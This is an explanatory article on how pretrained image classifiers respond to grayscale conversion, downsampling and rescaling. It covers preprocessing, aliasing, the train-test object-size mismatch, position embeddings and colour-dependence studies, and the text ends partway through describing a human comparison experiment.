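# How image classifiers handle grayscale, low-resolution and rescaled images

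## The classifier, its usual input and the ways that input can change

An image classifier is a computer program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "tabby cat" or "fire engine". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which compute the label through a long series of arithmetic operations. A training procedure adjusts the constants in that arithmetic, called weights, on labelled photographs until the output mostly agrees with the labels. Instead of training a network from scratch, most users download a pretrained one, whose weights are already fitted to a large collection of colour photographs, and run it on their own pictures. These may be security footage, satellite images or scans of old prints, and they often lack the colour or detail of the training photographs. Such differences can make a classifier much less accurate, and the size of the drop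 depends on details of the change that a phrase like "low resolution" leaves out.

### From pixels to a label

A network receives a colour photograph as an array of numbers. An image 224 pixels high and 224 wide has 50,176 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value from 0 to 255, which makes 150,528 numbers.

Most of the research uses two families of network. A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the array and records how strongly each spot matches each filter. Later layers do the same to the output of earlier ones, on coarser and coarser grids. ResNet-50, a convolutional network used in many of these studies, turns a 224 × 224-pixel input into a 7 × 7 grid with 2,048 numbers at each position. It averages each of these numbers over the 49 positions, and a last layer combines the averages into one score per class.

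The vision transformer is the newer design. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut the image into square patches and feed them to a transformer, a kind of network first built for sequences of words. An H×W image cut into P×P patches gives HW/P² patches, so a 224×224 image with 16×16 patches gives 196. The model adds a position embedding to each patch, a set of learned numbers that marks the patch's place in the image. An extra "classification token" passes through the layers with the patches, and its final state produces the class scores. Convolutional networks build the relation between neighbouring pixels into every layer, whereas a vision transformer has to learn nearly all spatial relations from data.

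Either way, the raw scores z₁, z₂ and so on become probabilities through the softmax function, which *Instance-Wise Monotonic Calibration by Constrained Transformation* (2025) gives as

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

The class with the largest probability is the prediction, and that probability is the model's confidence. For example, if three classes have scores 5, 3 and 1, their softmax probabilities are 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. If blurring the photograph changes the scores to 2.5, 2 and 1.5, the label stays the same but the confidence drops to 51%. Confidence can therefore change when correctness does not. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) showed that neural networks are often poorly calibrated, meaning that their confidence does not match their actual rate of success. A plain softmax also cannot output "none of these", because its probabilities must add up to 100% over the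 known classes.

Vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text, replace the last layer with a comparison between image and text. The user writes a short description for each class, such as "a photo of a" followed by the label, and the class score measures how closely the image's vector aligns with the description's vector. The softmax step is the same.

### ImageNet and its standard preparation

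Image classifiers are usually trained on the part of ImageNet used for a yearly competition. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes 1,281,167 training photographs and 50,000 validation photographs, gathered from Flickr and search engines, each with one of 1,000 labels. The classes do not overlap, but some are very similar, such as the 120 breeds of dog. Objects tend to be large in the frame, taking up an average of 35.8% of the picture across all classes and 24.1% across the 537 classes with the smallest objects.

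According to *Understanding the impact of image and input resolution on deep digital pathology* (2022), the photographs vary in size, averaging 472 pixels wide and 405 high, with standard deviations of 208 and 179. Networks need a fixed input size for efficient training, conventionally 224 × 224 pixels.

Photographs are brought to that size differently in training and testing. *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy* (Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual training method, which picks a random rectangle covering about 8% to 100% of the photograph's area and resizes it to 224 × 224. *Problem-dependent attention and effort in neural networks with applications to image resolution* (2022) describes the test procedure, which has no random step. It resizes the photograph so that its shorter side measures 256 pixels, cuts out the central 224 × 224 square, then normalises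 the colours. A photograph of 500 × 375 pixels shrinks to 341 × 256, and the central square keeps 57% of that area. Normalising means dividing each pixel value by 255, subtracting the average of its channel over the training photographs (0.485 for red, 0.456 for green, 0.406 for blue) and dividing by the channel's standard deviation (0.229, 0.224 and 0.225).

This recipe magnifies objects during training, so an object in a test image has on average only about 80% of the apparent size (the number of pixels it spans) that it has in training. Some training crops are also enlarged beyond their original resolution. A crop covering 8% of an average ImageNet photograph is roughly 120 pixels on a side, and the recipe stretches it to 224. A pretrained network has therefore been trained on some slightly blurry images, but not on images built from only 16 rows of pixels, at least not through this recipe.

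### Removing colour

Grayscale conversion replaces the three values of a pixel by one weighted brightness:

Y = 0.299 R + 0.587 G + 0.114 B.

The weights come from television. The International Telecommunication Union's standard *Studio encoding parameters of digital television* (2011) applies them to gamma-corrected signals, whose values have been adjusted along a curve and are no longer proportional to the light that reached the camera. Ordinary image files also hold gamma-corrected values. Since a pretrained network expects three channels, experimenters copy Y into all three. Singh, Bay and Mirabile did this in *Assessing The Importance Of Colours For CNNs In Object Recognition* (2020), with the red weight shortened to 0.29.

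In grayscale, a red pixel (200, 30, 30) becomes 59.8 + 17.6 + 3.4 = 80.8 and a green pixel (0, 138, 0) becomes 81.0. Both round to 81 and reach the network as (81, 81, 81), so a red berry would be indistinguishable from a green leaf behind it if these were their exact colours. Such collisions are unavoidable because about 16.8 million possible colours share 256 grey levels, an average of some 65,000 per level. Shape and texture remain visible only where neighbouring regions differ in brightness.

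Which colours become the same grey depends on the formula. A plain average of the three values turns the same red into 87 and the same green into 46, which are easy to tell apart. *Color-to-Grayscale* (Kanan and Cottrell, 2012) compared thirteen conversions on faces, textures and objects and found that the choice changed recognition accuracy. A plain average of the gamma-corrected values ranked best overall, and taking the largest of the three channels ranked worst. This ranking is weak evidence about deep networks, because the study used hand-designed image features and very few training pictures, and the differences shrank on the dataset with the most training pictures and the least variation in lighting. Two studies that both report "grayscale accuracy" may have used different conversions.

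### Three changes that share one name

"Low resolution" and "rescaling" each cover several operations. For example, a dog might fill a 134 × 134 pixel square in a 224 × 224 photograph, which is 35.8% of the picture, the ImageNet average. Shrinking the whole photograph to a 64 × 64 thumbnail reduces the dog's span to 38 pixels and the total number of pixels from 50,176 to 4,096. The effect on the classifier then depends on how the thumbnail is fed into the network.

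**Downsampling and restoring** an image means shrinking it to a thumbnail, then enlarging it back to 224 × 224. The dog again spans 134 pixels in the same place, but its outline is soft and its fur is smeared, because enlarging only fills in values between the remaining pixels. *LR0.FM* (Pathak, Marjit and colleagues, 2025) benchmarks vision-language models this way, shrinking images to 16, 32, 64 or 128 pixels and then applying each model's normal preparation. *Problem-dependent attention and effort in neural networks* shrinks images the same way before the usual resize to 256. The central crop then trims the edges, so a "32-pixel" image in that test reaches the network with only about 28 pixels' worth of detail across.

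**Smaller input size.** ResNet-50 accepts the 64 × 64 thumbnail without resizing because its filters can slide over an array of any size, but its final grid is then 2 × 2 instead of 7 × 7. Averaging over four positions gives different statistics from averaging over 49. Touvron and colleagues found that the share of exact zeros among the averages rose from 0.5% to 29.8%, so the last layer receives values outside the range it was trained on. A vision transformer with 16-pixel patches gets 16 patches instead of 196, and its position embeddings no longer fit. The common fix, described in *ResFormer* (Tian, Wu and colleagues, 2022), is to keep the patch size and interpolate the embeddings to the new grid. This works badly when images are small relative to those used in training. In that paper, a transformer fine-tuned at 384 pixels lost 6.18 points of accuracy at 224, the size most networks normally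 use.

**Zooming out on a fixed canvas** puts the thumbnail in the middle of the usual 224 × 224 array and fills the rest with zeros. The dog still spans 38 pixels. The picture occupies exactly 16 of a vision transformer's 196 patches, and the other 180 hold only padding. Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) zoomed out this way in *ImageNet-Hard*. To zoom in, they enlarged the image past 224 pixels and cut a 224-pixel window from it. At twice its usual size, the dog would span 268 pixels, wider than the window, so the network would get only part of the dog and very little background.

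| Treatment of the photograph | Array given to the network | Span of the dog | Final grid in ResNet-50 | 16-pixel patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 224 × 224 | 134 pixels | 7 × 7 | 196 |
| Downsample to 64 and restore | 224 × 224 | 134 pixels, blurred | 7 × 7 | 196 |
| Input size of 64 | 64 × 64 | 38 pixels | 2 × 2 | 16 |
| Zoom out to 64 on a fixed canvas | 224 × 224 | 38 pixels | 7 × 7 | 196, of which 180 padding |

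All three altered arrays derive from the same 4,096 pixels, so they carry practically the same information about the dog. If a network's accuracy differs between them, the cause must be the size of the object, the size of the array or the padding, not missing detail. A result for one of these operations therefore does not predict the result for another.

### Covariate shift and semantic shift

Grayscale conversion and the three resolution changes alter the images but not their labels. Researchers call this covariate shift. In the notation of *ImageNet-OOD* (2023), where x is the image and y is the label, the distribution of images differs between training and testing, P_train(x) ≠ P_test(x), but the relation of label to image stays the same, P_train(y|x) = P_test(y|x). In semantic shift, the test images belong to classes that were absent from training. For an ImageNet classifier, a grey photograph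 of a beagle is a covariate shift, and a sharp colour photograph of something outside the 1,000 classes is a semantic shift. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two as independent axes, and an image can shift along both.

The formal definition fits strong degradation only loosely. When a photograph of a husky is shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels, the experimenter still marks "husky" as the right answer. But many other dogs would have produced nearly the same 256 pixels, so the probability of "husky" given those pixels is lower than it was given the original photograph. No classifier could therefore recover all of the lost accuracy.

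Both kinds of shift are called "out-of-distribution", which causes a lot of confusion. Spratling (2023), in *A Comprehensive Assessment Benchmark for Rigorously Evaluating Deep Learning Image Classifiers*, traces the confusion to the word "distribution". In research on out-of-distribution generalisation, it means the distribution of the images, so the pictures look different but the classifier should still name the object. In research on out-of-distribution detection, it mainly means the distribution of the labels, so the object is of an unknown kind and the classifier should decline to name it. A detector that rejects every grey photograph may therefore look suitably cautious to people who study detection, while people who study generalisation would object that the classifier could perhaps have labelled those photographs correctly. Spratling prefers "unknown class rejection" for the detection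 task, and adds that any image outside the training set is in some sense out of distribution, so the boundary is arbitrary.

### Top-1 accuracy and relative accuracy

Top-1 accuracy is the share of images whose highest-scoring label is correct. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) define relative accuracy as accuracy on the altered images divided by accuracy on the originals. Touvron and colleagues' ResNet-50, trained at 224 pixels, scored 77.0% on the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs at an input size of 224 and 65.4% at 128, a loss of 11.6 percentage points and a relative accuracy of 65.4 / 77.0 = 85%. At an input size of 64 it scored 29.4%, a relative accuracy of 38%.

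The ratio makes strong and weak models comparable, but it is misleading when a model's original accuracy was close to chance. Pathak and colleagues describe a small vision-language model tested on a dataset of 100 aircraft types. It scored 2.7% on the full-size images and 1% on images shrunk to 16 pixels, for a relative accuracy of 37%. The ResNet-50's relative accuracy is almost the same, at 38%. But the aircraft model's 1% is no better than guessing among 100 types, while the ResNet-50's 29.4% is nearly 300 times the guessing rate for 1,000 classes. To correct for this, they multiply the ratio by 1 − exp(−200 E²), where E is the gap between the model's original accuracy and chance. For the aircraft model, E is 0.017 and the 37% falls to about 2%. For the ResNet-50, E is 0.769 and the ratio hardly changes.

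## What theory predicts when an image is resized

A classifier can lose accuracy on a resized image because the image holds less detail, or because the size of its objects and the network's average activations no longer match those in training. Retraining could in principle remove the mismatch, but no change to the network can restore the missing detail. Sampling theory quantifies the lost detail, and the geometry of training crops predicts much of the mismatch.

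### The finest detail a grid can hold

A light stripe and an adjacent dark stripe make one cycle, and the more cycles there are across an image, the finer its detail. Each cycle needs at least two pixels, one for the light stripe and one for the dark. This is the Nyquist theorem, which *Delving Deeper into Anti-aliasing in ConvNets* (2020) states as a sampling rate of at least twice the highest frequency in the signal. A row of 224 pixels can hold at most 112 cycles, and a row of 32 pixels at most 16.

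Shrinking a photograph from 224 × 224 to 32 × 32 reduces the pixel count from 50,176 to 1,024, a factor of 49. A dog that spanned 134 pixels now spans 19, which can represent at most nine or ten cycles of a pattern across its body. That is probably enough for the outline of a head and legs, but not for the texture of fur.

When software shrinks an image by dropping pixels, detail finer than the limit can reappear as false patterns, an effect called aliasing. Suppose a photograph 224 pixels wide shows a fence with 28 pickets, one every 8 pixels. Keeping every seventh pixel gives a row of 32 samples, each 7/8 of a cycle after the one before. Steps of 7/8 of a cycle forwards produce the same values as steps of 1/8 of a cycle backwards, so the small image shows 4 broad bands that do not exist in the scene. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) illustrates aliasing with a photograph of a brick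 wall, whose regular rows turn into noise-like speckle after naive shrinking but stay recognisable if the software blurs the image first.

*Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks* (2025) gives the general formula. Let V be the spectrum of the image, meaning the strength of each possible stripe pattern at horizontal and vertical frequencies ω_x and ω_y. If the software keeps one pixel in d along each direction, the new spectrum is

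V↓[ω_x, ω_y] = (1/d²) Σ_{k,ℓ} V[ω_x − 2πk/d, ω_y − 2πℓ/d].

For d = 7 the sum has 49 terms. One is the true coarse content of the picture, and the other 48 are alias copies, fine patterns that have moved into the coarse range. The copies disappear only if V is close to zero outside the range from −π/d to π/d, so the blur has to come before the shrinking. Shrinking removes the fine detail either way, but without the blur that detail also distorts the coarse detail that remains.

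When shrinking an image, resizing software usually blurs it by widening the interpolation curve in proportion to the shrinkage. Shocher (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Image Scaling*, shows that under this rule, halving an image twice generally gives a different result from shrinking it to a quarter in one step. In a test on 50 image crops, Shocher shrank each from 2,047 to 255 pixels either directly or in two to five steps. The number of steps changed some of a classifier's predictions when common software libraries did the resizing, but almost none when the resizing operators were derived from a model of the camera's own blur. The test is small and measures the stability of predictions, not their accuracy. Still, two experiments on "32-pixel images" may use slightly different images if one shrank the photographs directly and the other started from 256-pixel copies.

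Enlarging the thumbnail back to 224 × 224 does not undo any of this. Infinitely many sharp images shrink to the same thumbnail, because they can differ in fine patterns that the blur removes. An enlarging method can return only one of these images, and Shocher's returns the one that adds no new frequencies.

### Aliasing inside the network

Convolutional networks also shrink their intermediate results. A filter with a stride of 2 moves two positions at a time, so its output has half as many rows and columns. ResNet-50 halves its grid five times, from 224 × 224 to 7 × 7. *Spatial Frequency Modulation for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) points out that each halving lowers the frequency limit to a quarter of a cycle per position of the incoming grid, and that finer detail aliases.

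In principle a network could learn to blur before each halving of the resolution, since a blur is a filter. Ribeiro and Schön (2021) tested this in *How Convolutional Neural Networks Deal with Aliasing*. They found that networks could use redundant channels to distinguish fine oscillations in the input. But a trained image classifier did not prevent aliasing in its intermediate layers, although it could have implemented the necessary filters.

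The best-known symptom is sensitivity to small shifts. If a photograph moves by one pixel, a strided layer samples different positions, so its output is not just a shifted copy of the old one. InceptionResNetV2 is a convolutional network whose layers together shrink the grid 60-fold in each direction, so its output is guaranteed to stay the same only for shifts by multiples of 60 pixels. Azulay and Weiss (2018) calculate in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* that this is one in 3,600 possible shifts.

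The obvious fix for aliasing is to add a blur to every step that halves the resolution. *Impact of Aliasing on Generalization in Deep Convolutional Networks* (2021) recommends placing the blur immediately before subsampling, so that earlier layers can still use the fine detail. Blurring the input image heavily would also prevent aliasing, but it would remove that detail before any filter could respond to it.

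Blurring is only a partial fix because the nonlinear steps between layers create new fine detail. Squaring a wave, for example, produces a wave of twice the frequency, and a function with a sharp corner, such as ReLU (which sets negative values to zero), produces frequencies without an upper limit. *Alias-Free Convnets* (Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry, 2023) therefore replaces the usual functions with polynomials, which raise the highest frequency only by a known factor. The network first enlarges the grid enough to hold the new frequencies, then filters out the excess before shrinking the grid again. Its output stays the same even when the image moves by a fraction of a pixel.

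Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, extended the idea to transformers, starting from an existing design called XCiT. Cutting an image into 16-pixel patches reduces its resolution 16-fold in one step, and a single blur strong enough to prevent aliasing would wipe out most of the detail. They used a series of smaller reductions instead, each with its own filter. Attention, the step in which a transformer combines information across patches, also had to tolerate shifts. Ordinary attention compares each patch with every other patch, and all of these comparisons change when the image moves. XCiT instead compares channels, summing over all positions, and the sum stays the same because a shift moves both channels together.

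The larger alias-free model scored 81.8% on ImageNet, against 82.0% for the original XCiT. A random half-pixel shift changed 0.6% of its predictions, compared with 10.2% for the original. When the experimenters picked the worst whole-pixel shift of up to six pixels for each image, the original's accuracy fell to 70.9% and the alias-free model's to 81.3%. These shifts wrapped the image around its edges, which does not happen in real photographs, but the alias-free model also did best under more realistic shifts. Training the alias-free model took 487 hours, compared with 69 for the original on the same eight graphics cards, mostly because of the extra filtering.

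These designs probably help less with resized images than their shift results suggest. A network that tolerates shifts may not tolerate changes of scale, and an alias-free network can still do badly on small objects. Also, a photograph that has been shrunk to 32 pixels with proper blurring and then enlarged contains almost nothing above 16 cycles per image. ResNet-50's feature maps can hold 56 cycles after the first halving and 28 after the second, so there is less left to alias than in a sharp photograph.

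### Why objects are larger in training than in testing

Touvron and colleagues derived the size mismatch from the standard preparation recipe. They model an object as a flat square of side R at distance Z from the camera. In a photograph of H × W pixels it spans

r = k √(HW) · R/Z

pixels, where k depends on the camera's angle of view and is close to 1 for most cameras.

Let σ² be the fraction of the photograph's area that the random training crop covers. PyTorch, a widely used software library, draws σ² uniformly between 0.08 and 1, so σ lies between 0.28 and 1. For a square photograph and a square crop, the crop has a side of σ√(HW) pixels. Resizing it to 224 multiplies every length by 224/(σ√(HW)), which gives the object a size of

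r_train = k · 224 · (R/Z) / σ.

The size of the original photograph cancels out. In testing, the resize to 256 multiplies every length by 256/√(HW), and the central crop leaves lengths unchanged. The object's size is then

r_test = k · 256 · (R/Z).

Dividing the second by the first leaves r_test / r_train = σ · 256/224 = 1.143 σ. The average of σ when σ² is uniform between 0.28² and 1 is

(2/3) · (1 − 0.28³) / (1 − 0.28²) = (2/3) · 0.978 / 0.922 ≈ 0.708,

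so the expected ratio is 1.143 × 0.708 = 0.81, which Touvron and colleagues give as about 0.80.

For example, a dog might span 200 pixels in a 500 × 500 photograph. In testing it always spans 102 pixels. In training it spans 127 pixels when σ has its average value, 90 with the largest crop, and 320 with the smallest, which is wider than the 224-pixel window. Objects are smaller in training than in testing only when the crop covers more than about 77% of the photograph, which happens for roughly a quarter of the crops.

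The expected ratio of 0.80 depends on the software. Chou (2026), in *You May Be Running the Wrong Inception Crop*, found that the standard TensorFlow version of the same recipe draws the crop's height uniformly instead of its area, which makes small crops more common. With the same limits of 0.28 and 1, the average σ would then be 0.64 and the expected ratio 0.73, so a network trained with TensorFlow should have a larger mismatch than one trained with PyTorch. Chou did not test this prediction, but did compare the two versions at the usual input size. With a minimum crop area of 5%, a small vision transformer scored 65.6% with the TensorFlow version and 67.4% with the PyTorch version after 30 passes through the training data, but the two were level after 300 passes.

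### The sweep over test sizes

If objects in testing are 0.80 times their training size, making the input 1/0.80 = 1.25 times as large should correct the mismatch. For a network trained at 224 pixels, that means an input size of about 280. Touvron and colleagues tested their ResNet-50 at eight sizes without changing its weights. The expected object sizes in the table come from the formula above, with the shorter side always 8/7 of the input size.

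| Input size | Expected object size, test ÷ training | Final grid | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.23 | 2 × 2 | 29.4% |
| 128 | 0.46 | 4 × 4 | 65.4% |
| 224 | 0.81 | 7 × 7 | 77.0% |
| 256 | 0.92 | 8 × 8 | 78.0% |
| 288 | 1.04 | 9 × 9 | 78.4% |
| 320 | 1.16 | 10 × 10 | 78.3% |
| 384 | 1.39 | 12 × 12 | 77.7% |
| 448 | 1.62 | 14 × 14 | 76.6% |

The best size is 288, close to the predicted 280. This match alone is not conclusive, because a 288-pixel image also holds more detail than a 224-pixel one. To separate the two explanations, Touvron and colleagues retrained the network with fixed-size crops, which do not magnify objects. This control works fairly well. The gain from larger test images shrank from 1.4 points to 0.6, and the best size fell to 256. At 384 pixels the network scored almost 3 points less than at 224. Most of the benefit of larger inputs therefore comes from training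 on randomly sized crops.

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2020) provide a second check in *Resolution Switchable Networks for Runtime Efficient Image Recognition*. They trained a single ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on both 224-pixel and 96-pixel versions of each image. The 96-pixel copies lower the average object size in training, so they should help the network on 224-pixel test images, while the 224-pixel copies should hurt it on 96-pixel ones. The network was 1.6 points more accurate at 224 pixels than one trained only at that size, and 0.8 points less accurate at 96. More varied training data may explain some of the gain at 224, but it would not explain the loss at 96.

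Resizing the input changes the distribution of ResNet-50's final channel averages as well as the size of objects. At an input size of 64, more of these averages are exactly zero, because a channel averages to zero only if it is inactive at every position of the final grid, which is much more likely with 4 positions than with 49. If a channel had an independent 10% chance of being active at each position, its average would be zero 0.6% of the time on a 7 × 7 grid and 66% of the time on a 2 × 2 grid. Real activations are not independent across positions, and the measured share of zeros rises less, from 0.5% to 29.8%. The share of averages above 2 also rises, from 1.2% to 11.9%, because a strong response at one position is averaged with 3 others instead of 48. At 448 pixels, the averages include fewer zeros and vary less than in training. This may be why accuracy declines there, although the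 objects are also too large at that size.

It is less clear how much of the accuracy loss at 64 pixels comes from these averages. Touvron and colleagues tried rescaling them so that their overall distribution matched the one at 224, and accuracy at 64 stayed at 29.4%. They suggest that a single correction for all channels may be too crude, and that the earlier convolutional layers may behave differently on small inputs. Fine-tuning the last layers at the test size raises accuracy, but it remains far below the network's accuracy on large images.

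Accuracy also fluctuated when Touvron and colleagues increased the test size one pixel at a time, with drops at multiples of 32 and a large one just after 256. ResNet-50 shrinks its input 32-fold, so its final grid gains a row and a column at these points. Sizes that do not fit the network's strides also leave part of the image's margin out of the calculation, so the main experiments used only multiples of 32.

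### Patches and position codes

A vision transformer usually predicts the class from the classification token, so input size affects it differently. Each patch is 16 pixels wide at any image size, so a 32 × 32 image gives only 4 patches and a 384 × 384 image gives 576. The dog is about eight patches wide at 224 pixels but between two and three at 64, so each patch has to summarise a much larger part of the animal.

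The position embeddings form a learned table with one entry for each place in the training grid. Dosovitskiy and colleagues interpolate this table to a new grid according to each patch's place in the original image. For a 64 × 64 input, this shrinks a 14 × 14 table to 4 × 4, so neighbouring patches receive embeddings that were 3.5 grid steps apart in training. For a 384 × 384 input, it enlarges the table to 24 × 24, and neighbours are only 0.58 of a step apart. Any part of the network that learned to attend to a neighbour one step away will now attend to the wrong place.

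Interpolation can also shorten the codes, because the average of two perpendicular vectors of length 1 has a length of 0.71. Chu, Tian and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional Positional Encodings for Vision Transformers*, used a form of interpolation that roughly preserves length when they fine-tuned a 224-pixel transformer at 384 pixels. Without it, accuracy dropped by more than 6%.

Rotary position codes need no stretching, because they rotate the vectors that attention compares by an angle that a formula can compute for any new position. *ViT-5* (2026) combines rotary codes with a learned table, and its models, trained at 224 pixels, show no noticeable drop in performance between 224 and 512. DeiT-III, an older transformer with only a learned table, does best near 224 and gets rapidly worse as the input grows. The two designs differ in several other ways, so this comparison does not isolate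 the effect of the position codes.

*Patch n' Pack* (2023) uses a simpler method, learning one code for each row and one for each column, then adding the two for each patch. A 352-pixel image has 22 rows and 22 columns of patches, so it needs 44 codes instead of 484. Each code therefore occurs in far more training images, including the codes for the edge of the largest grids, which are rarely trained in a full table. In tests at a range of sizes, this worked better than interpolating the table of a transformer trained at one size.

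Position codes may matter less for small images than these designs suggest. In *Active Spatial Guidance*, Liu, Li and Yang (2026) trained transformers on 100 ImageNet classes at 224 pixels. At 160 pixels, a transformer with no position codes and one with a learned table of them each lost about 7 points of accuracy.

### Telling lost detail from mismatch

Information theory gives a strict definition of lost detail. If y is the label, x the image and z any processed version of x, then

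I(z; y) ≤ I(x; y),

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. This is the data processing inequality. Shrinking a photograph can only reduce what it reveals about its label, and no enlarging or sharpening method that works from the thumbnail alone can raise it again.

The inequality limits an ideal classifier, and real ones fall short of the ideal. *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?* (2025) studies a two-class problem and finds a processing step that improves results even for a classifier that approaches the ideal as its training data grow. So if enlarging a thumbnail raises a network's accuracy, the thumbnail already contained label information that the network was failing to use, and that part of the loss came from a mismatch.

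Touvron and colleagues' results can be used to roughly separate the loss caused by a mismatch between training and test sizes from the loss caused by missing detail. Their ResNet-50 trained at 224 pixels lost 47.6 points when the input size fell from 224 to 64. The same architecture trained at 64 pixels scored 63.2% at that size, 33.8 points more than the 224-pixel network. About 70% of the loss therefore came from a mismatch that training could correct. Missing detail accounts for at most the remaining 13.8 points, because a better network or training method might recover some of them too. At 128 pixels, training at that size recovered a similar share, 7.9 of the 11.6 points lost.

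The reverse experiment shows the effect of mismatch without any loss of detail. The network trained at 64 pixels improved to 68.2% accuracy on 128-pixel images, then fell to 13.0% at 448. The 448-pixel images contain everything in the 64-pixel versions and much more, so the entire drop comes from object sizes, grids and averages that differ from those in training.

The same reasoning applies when a network trained at 224 pixels is given a 64-pixel thumbnail, which can be enlarged to 224, fed in at its original size, or placed on a padded canvas. Enlarging it should usually give the best accuracy, because blur is then the only possible mismatch. The theory gives no ranking for the other two, because the derivation does not cover the effect of padding.

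## Controlled tests with colour removed

Grayscale conversion is easier to study than resizing. It preserves the object's size and outline and the shape of the input array, so a drop in accuracy can only come from the missing colour or from the formula that merges the three channels. A pretrained network has also already seen some grey photographs. For a colour experiment in *Impact of Colour on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, De and Pedersen excluded the ImageNet validation photographs that were already colourless, which left 49,101 of the 50,000. If the same share of the training photographs, 1.8%, is grey, a network sees about 23,000 of them in every pass through the training set.

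Removing colour has reduced networks' accuracy by anywhere from almost nothing to four fifths. The size of the drop depends heavily on which classes the network has to tell apart, which photographs the experimenters choose and how the network was trained.

### Which classes depend on colour

In *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*, Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017) converted the ImageNet validation photographs to grayscale and tested GoogLeNet, a convolutional network from 2014, on them. Scores fell most for food, by 67 points for dishes, 60 for fruits and 43 for vegetables, and the network often mistook these photographs for tableware, cookware, fungi or fish. Scores for most groups of man-made objects hardly changed. Electronic equipment and seats lost nothing, measuring instruments lost 1 point, and wheeled vehicles and structures lost 3 points each.

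The training photographs explain the difference. Cars come in many colours, so a network cannot learn to recognise them by colour, while ripe strawberries are always red. In one intermediate layer of GoogLeNet, the filter most relevant to strawberries responds to red objects, the next two to dots and bumps, and the fourth to triangular natural shapes. Neither grey nor unripe strawberries activate the red filter, so the network often gets both wrong. A few man-made objects with a typical colour also lost a lot, including lifeboats (84 points), tennis balls (58), jack-o'-lanterns (48) and lipsticks (42). The network relied on colour to recognise lifeboats even though they have a distinctive shape.

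The ranking of these groups is more reliable than the exact figures. Alsallakh and colleagues describe the scores as group-level precision, the share of images assigned to a group that belong there. But the confusions they report, with fruit classified as cookware, would mainly lower recall, the share of a group's images that the network assigns to it. Neither measure counts mistaking one fruit for another as an error.

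Singh and colleagues looked at whole datasets instead of class groups. They trained ResNet-18 on the colour photographs of six datasets, once from random weights and once from weights pretrained on ImageNet. The table shows the models' accuracy on the colour and grey versions of the same test images.

| Dataset | Classes | From random weights, colour → grey | From ImageNet weights, colour → grey | Relative accuracy, ImageNet weights |
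|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 (animals and vehicles) | 10 | 70.3% → 64.1% | 88.1% → 80.6% | 91% |
| Oxford Pets (cat and dog breeds) | 37 | 68.6% → 47.8% | 88.5% → 72.1% | 81% |
| Oxford Flowers | 102 | 92.0% → 16.9% | 97.4% → 64.8% | 67% |
| CIFAR-100 (mixed objects) | 100 | 59.1% → 29.9% | 61.4% → 34.1% | 56% |
| Tiny ImageNet (mixed objects) | 200 | 40.9% → 19.4% | 47.5% → 24.4% | 51% |
| CUB-200 (bird species) | 200 | 61.4% → 12.4% | 77.4% → 31.0% | 40% |

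The networks trained from random weights on flowers and birds lost about 80% of their accuracy in grey. With only about 6,000 training photographs each, they apparently learned to rely almost entirely on colour. Pretraining raised the flower network's accuracy much more in grey (from 16.9% to 64.8%) than in colour (from 92.0% to 97.4%), probably because the network had already learned useful shapes and textures from ImageNet.

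Singh and colleagues suggest that datasets with more classes may depend more on colour, since STL-10 and Pets have the fewest classes and lost the least. This is plausible, but the experiment cannot establish it because the datasets also differ in resolution. CIFAR-100 images are only 32 pixels wide and Tiny ImageNet images 64, so they have less fine detail to make up for missing colour. The flower network also lost less than the CIFAR-100 network despite having about as many classes. The type of network mattered less than the dataset. DenseNet-121, MobileNet-v2 and BagNet-9 (which can only use patches of 9 × 9 pixels) showed a similar pattern across the datasets when trained from random weights.

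Singh and colleagues also switched the three colour channels, so that strawberries turned blue. ResNet-18 did worse on these images than on grey ones in all six datasets. With ImageNet weights, its accuracy on birds was 31.0% in grey and 17.6% with switched channels.

De and Pedersen found something similar on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. When they kept only the blue channel of each photograph and set the other two to zero, a ResNet's accuracy fell from 78.3% to 18.6%. Networks labelled many of the blue pictures as jellyfish and other underwater things, or as night scenes. The same ResNet scored 67.4% on grey pictures, which also hold just one value per pixel, so misleading colour probably causes much of the drop in accuracy on the blue pictures.

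De and Pedersen made their grey pictures in an unusual way, however. They set the saturation to zero in a colour system called HSV (hue, saturation, value), where "value" is the largest of a pixel's red, green and blue numbers, so every pixel gets its largest number in all three channels. This keeps apart some colours that the weighted formula merges, such as those of the red berry and the green leaf described earlier, but it also brightens every saturated colour. The method ranked last in Kanan and Cottrell's comparison, and De and Pedersen's losses may partly reflect the unusual brightness.

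With that reservation, the losses varied a lot between networks. AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012, fell from 56.7% to 32.6%, keeping 57% of its accuracy. The ResNet kept 86%. EfficientNet-B7, a large convolutional network, fell from 84.8% to 79.7% and kept 94%. Within the EfficientNet family, the share of accuracy kept rose fairly steadily from the smallest network to the largest, but the larger versions also take larger input images, so network size may not be the only reason.

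### People and networks on sixteen categories

Burgert and colleagues tested how much networks depend on colour compared with shape and texture, and whether people are similar. They collected 800 photographs, 50 for each of 16 everyday categories such as dog, car and clock, and made four altered versions of each photograph. One was grey, one was smoothed to remove texture, and two were cut into tiles (3 × 3 or 6 × 6) that were then shuffled to break up shapes.

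Twenty people classified the photographs, in a design adapted from experiments by Geirhos and colleagues. Each person saw only one version of any photograph, so nobody could recognise a grey photograph from having seen it in colour. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by 200 milliseconds of visual noise to cut short further processing. Participants then clicked on one of 16 category names or on "not clear". An attention check appeared every 100 trials, and Burgert and colleagues excluded trials when someone failed it.

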